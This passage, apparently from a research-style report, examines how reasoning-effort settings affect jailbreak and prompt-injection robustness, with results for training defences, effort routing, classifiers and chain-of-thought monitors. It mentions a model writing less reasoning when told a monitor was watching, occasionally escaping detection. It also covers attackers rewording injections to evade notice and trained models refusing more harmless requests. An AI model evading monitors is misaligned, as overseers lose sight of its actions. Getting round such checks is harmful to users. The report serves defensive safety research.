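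They also measured reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks of three difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, average reasoning length rose from 371 tokens to 1,096, yet attack success rose from 9% to 58%. At the hardest level, safety made up 24.8% of the reasoning when the model refused and only 6.4% when the jailbreak worked. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model about to refuse will naturally write more about safety. Still, the result shows that long reasoning gives little protection if the model uses it on the attacker's task.

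RAPO first trains the model to open its reasoning with a paragraph about safety whose length matches the difficulty of the request. It then applies reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is +1 for a safety paragraph of the right depth, 0 for one that is too shallow or too long, and −1 for one with no safety content. The second is +1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

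The table gives the range across six models for PreSafe (4 to 14 billion parameters) and across three for RAPO (1.5 to 8 billion). WildJailbreak and SorryBench are collections of jailbreak prompts, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Method | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | Three kinds of jailbreak from JailbreakBench, ASR | 26.2–88.7% | 0.0–6.1% |
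| PreSafe | StrongREJECT, ASR | 26.0–67.0% | 2.9–7.1% |
| PreSafe | WildJailbreak, ASR | 51.2–64.4% | 14.0–24.8% |
| PreSafe | Ordinary harmless requests refused | 4.0–16.8% | 7.0–13.8% |
| RAPO | SorryBench with attacks, ASR | 16.6–49.5% | 2.7–5.7% |
| RAPO | WildJailbreak, ASR | 62.3–70.9% | 5.6–15.8% |
| RAPO | XSTest requests not answered | 0.8–4.0% | 6.4–9.6% |

The two WildJailbreak rows are not comparable, because the teams used different judges and Wei and colleagues also counted harmful text in the reasoning.

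Both methods greatly reduced attack success. PreSafe's extra scoring layer seems to matter most against the harder attacks. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training without the layer lowered WildJailbreak success only from 64.4% to 53.6%, while the full method lowered it to 18.8%. Refusals of harmless requests fell in two of the six PreSafe models but almost tripled in another, from 4.0% to 11.4%. With RAPO, the share of XSTest requests that Qwen3-8B failed to answer rose from 0.8% to 9.6%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.0% to 60.3%.

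The evidence for RAPO's central idea is weaker than the evidence that the full method works. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first stage alone cut WildJailbreak success from 70.9% to 36.1%. Adding the reward for well-sized safety reasoning lowered it only to 34.4%, while adding the reward for the right outcome instead lowered it to 22.3%. Adding both lowered it to 15.8%. At the end of training, the judge rated only 22% of this model's safety paragraphs as adequate for the request.

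Chen and colleagues used attacks that others had developed against different models, so their results are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. Wei and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. Against Qwen3-1.7B, two automated attackers succeeded 17% and 19% of the time on a benchmark where plain harmful requests never succeeded. The attacking model was also Qwen3-1.7B, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

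The main experiments in both papers compare models before and after training, not at different reasoning lengths. In principle, both designs suit low effort. Shortening the chain of thought doesn't affect a refusal that comes before it, and a safety paragraph at the start remains if the chain is cut later. But RAPO needs some reasoning to work, and a low setting might shorten the safety paragraph too.

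PreSafe has a different weakness. A decision made before reasoning cannot use anything the model would discover only by reasoning, such as the meaning of a coded message or the purpose of a request split across a long text. Higher effort helped gpt-oss most on these split requests. PreSafe could therefore protect a model against obvious attacks at low effort but leave it dependent on long reasoning to catch disguised ones.

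### Removing the weakest settings

A developer can also choose not to offer the settings at which its model is weakest. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer the model with reasoning off. Its stated reason is monitoring, not jailbreaks. Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could, so with reasoning off it could carry out more complex misbehavior, and a monitor would see only its actions.

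OpenAI has not applied this to all its models. According to its developer guide, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept an effort of "none". In Chat Completions, OpenAI's older programming interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools only if the effort is "none". A developer who moves an existing Chat Completions agent to either model must switch to the newer interface or run the agent without reasoning, and agents are the products most exposed to prompt injection.

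Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 reject any request to disable thinking, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still accept such requests, according to *Adaptive thinking* in Amazon's AWS documentation. Even so, Claude may skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort.

A fixed effort setting is also of limited use if a sentence in the prompt can override it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but that in Anthropic's tests such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. This should make "think less" attacks harder, although Anthropic presents it as a change developers need to plan for, not as a defense. The guide does not report the same result for low effort, where the model reasons least.

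Removing "none" still leaves "low", where gpt-oss-120b was at its weakest. A minimum number of tokens would be a more reliable floor than a minimum label. For that model, the first 170 extra tokens brought most of the safety gain. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that many tokens would cost $8.50 per 1,000 requests. Many businesses could afford that, but it would be a large sum for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Every answer would also take slightly longer. People who run open models on their own computers could ignore any floor. A floor also wouldn't help in cases like the robot-arm tests, where extra reasoning made the model better at causing harm.

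### Raising effort only for risky requests

It would take less compute to run most requests at low effort and raise the level when a request looks dangerous. Zaremba and colleagues counted this flexibility as an advantage of reasoning. ChatGPT already does something similar when it switches a conversation to a reasoning model for safety.

Changing effort within a conversation used to force the provider to process the earlier text again at full price. Anthropic still describes it this way for Claude Opus 4.8, but OpenAI lets developers change the level on GPT-6 models without losing the stored text.

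The plan depends on the trigger. If the trigger catches a share r of attacks, and the attacks it catches are as hard to resist as those it misses, the failure rate is

r × f(high) + (1 − r) × f(low).

On average, gpt-oss has a failure rate of 19.6% at high effort and 73.0% at low. A trigger that switches the model from low to high effort on 90% of attacks would give a failure rate of 25%. If it also raised effort on 5% of harmless requests, harmless requests would use about 77 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 599 if everything ran at high effort. But if attackers learned to word their requests so that the trigger caught only 30%, the failure rate would rise to 57%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

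Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) give reasons to expect this in *False Floors*. They studied systems that send each request to one of several models rather than one of several effort levels, so their results apply only by analogy. But both kinds of system have to predict from a request whether it will lead to harm.

They scored such predictions by the chance that a predictor ranks a request that led to harm above one that did not, where 50% is guessing. The score was 86% when the test requests came from categories the predictor had seen in training, but 65% when they came from new categories. The lower figure is more relevant because a safety trigger exists mainly for new attacks. With new categories, the routing system usually sent every request to a single model, and almost all of its small gain came from choosing that model well.

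With agents, a router that reads only the user's request also has to choose before the agent opens the web page or email that contains the injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, even a perfect router of this kind would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. One model was already almost never harmed, which left little room for improvement, but the timing problem would exist with any set of models. A trigger for injections therefore has to check again after each tool result.

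The model might provide that check itself, by raising its effort when it notices something suspicious. In one set of attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina found that harm followed in 0.4% of episodes where the agent remarked on the planted text and in 63.1% of episodes where it did not. Such remarks look like an excellent trigger for raising effort, but the same judge decided both whether the agent had noticed and whether the attack had succeeded, which may have widened the gap.

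But an attacker who knew which model was in use could choose a wording the model was less likely to notice. With only three to six ready-made wordings to choose from, this attacker cut the share of episodes in which GPT-5.4 noticed the attack from 22.6% to 3.0%. No other model's rate changed, because the standard attack already used the wording each noticed least. In a simulated system that handed suspicious cases to a backup model, the same attack could raise or lower total harm, depending on the backup. In effort routing, the backup is the same model at higher effort, so routing only makes sense for models and tasks where higher effort has proved safer.

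A trigger for extra reasoning is harder for an attacker to manipulate if it depends on what the agent is about to do rather than on how a request reads. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but still needs the agent to make the payment or send the file. OpenAI's policy for office agents uses this kind of trigger, but it requires the user's approval instead of extra reasoning. OpenAI reports that the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Because the policy is itself an instruction, the model still has to recognize when it applies. Software that checks the action and then raises the effort or asks the user would depend less on the model's judgment.

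### Safeguards outside the model

A classifier that runs beside the model works the same way at every effort setting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version for Claude, which added 23.7% to the computation for each answer. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

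The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. A linear probe, which uses very little compute, checks every exchange while the model writes, and a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 does a more thorough check. In testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight target questions. The system refused 0.05% of real queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongly blocked requests should be lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a compute overhead of 3.5% relative to the previous system, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 23.7%.

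When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 decline a request, developers can have it run again automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Anthropic, so a wrongly blocked request can still be answered. The second model starts over without Fable's reasoning, so the protection then depends on how robust that model is.

Attackers can target classifiers too, and a classifier they have learned to evade fails at every effort level. In an account of its work with government testers, OpenAI says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, both by hand and with automated attacks. OpenAI then used those jailbreaks to measure and strengthen the monitors.

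Safeguards against prompt injection have a more mixed record. The figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface mean that safeguards prevented only about 27% of the breaches that otherwise occurred within 200 attempts. Newer models have done much better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In Gray Swan's broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

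Monitors that read the chain of thought do depend on effort. OpenAI found that telling Astra a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. For Astra's customers, OpenAI therefore uses a monitor that also reads the agent's actions and covers every session in which the model uses tools, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. That monitor runs asynchronously, so an alert can arrive after the agent has acted.
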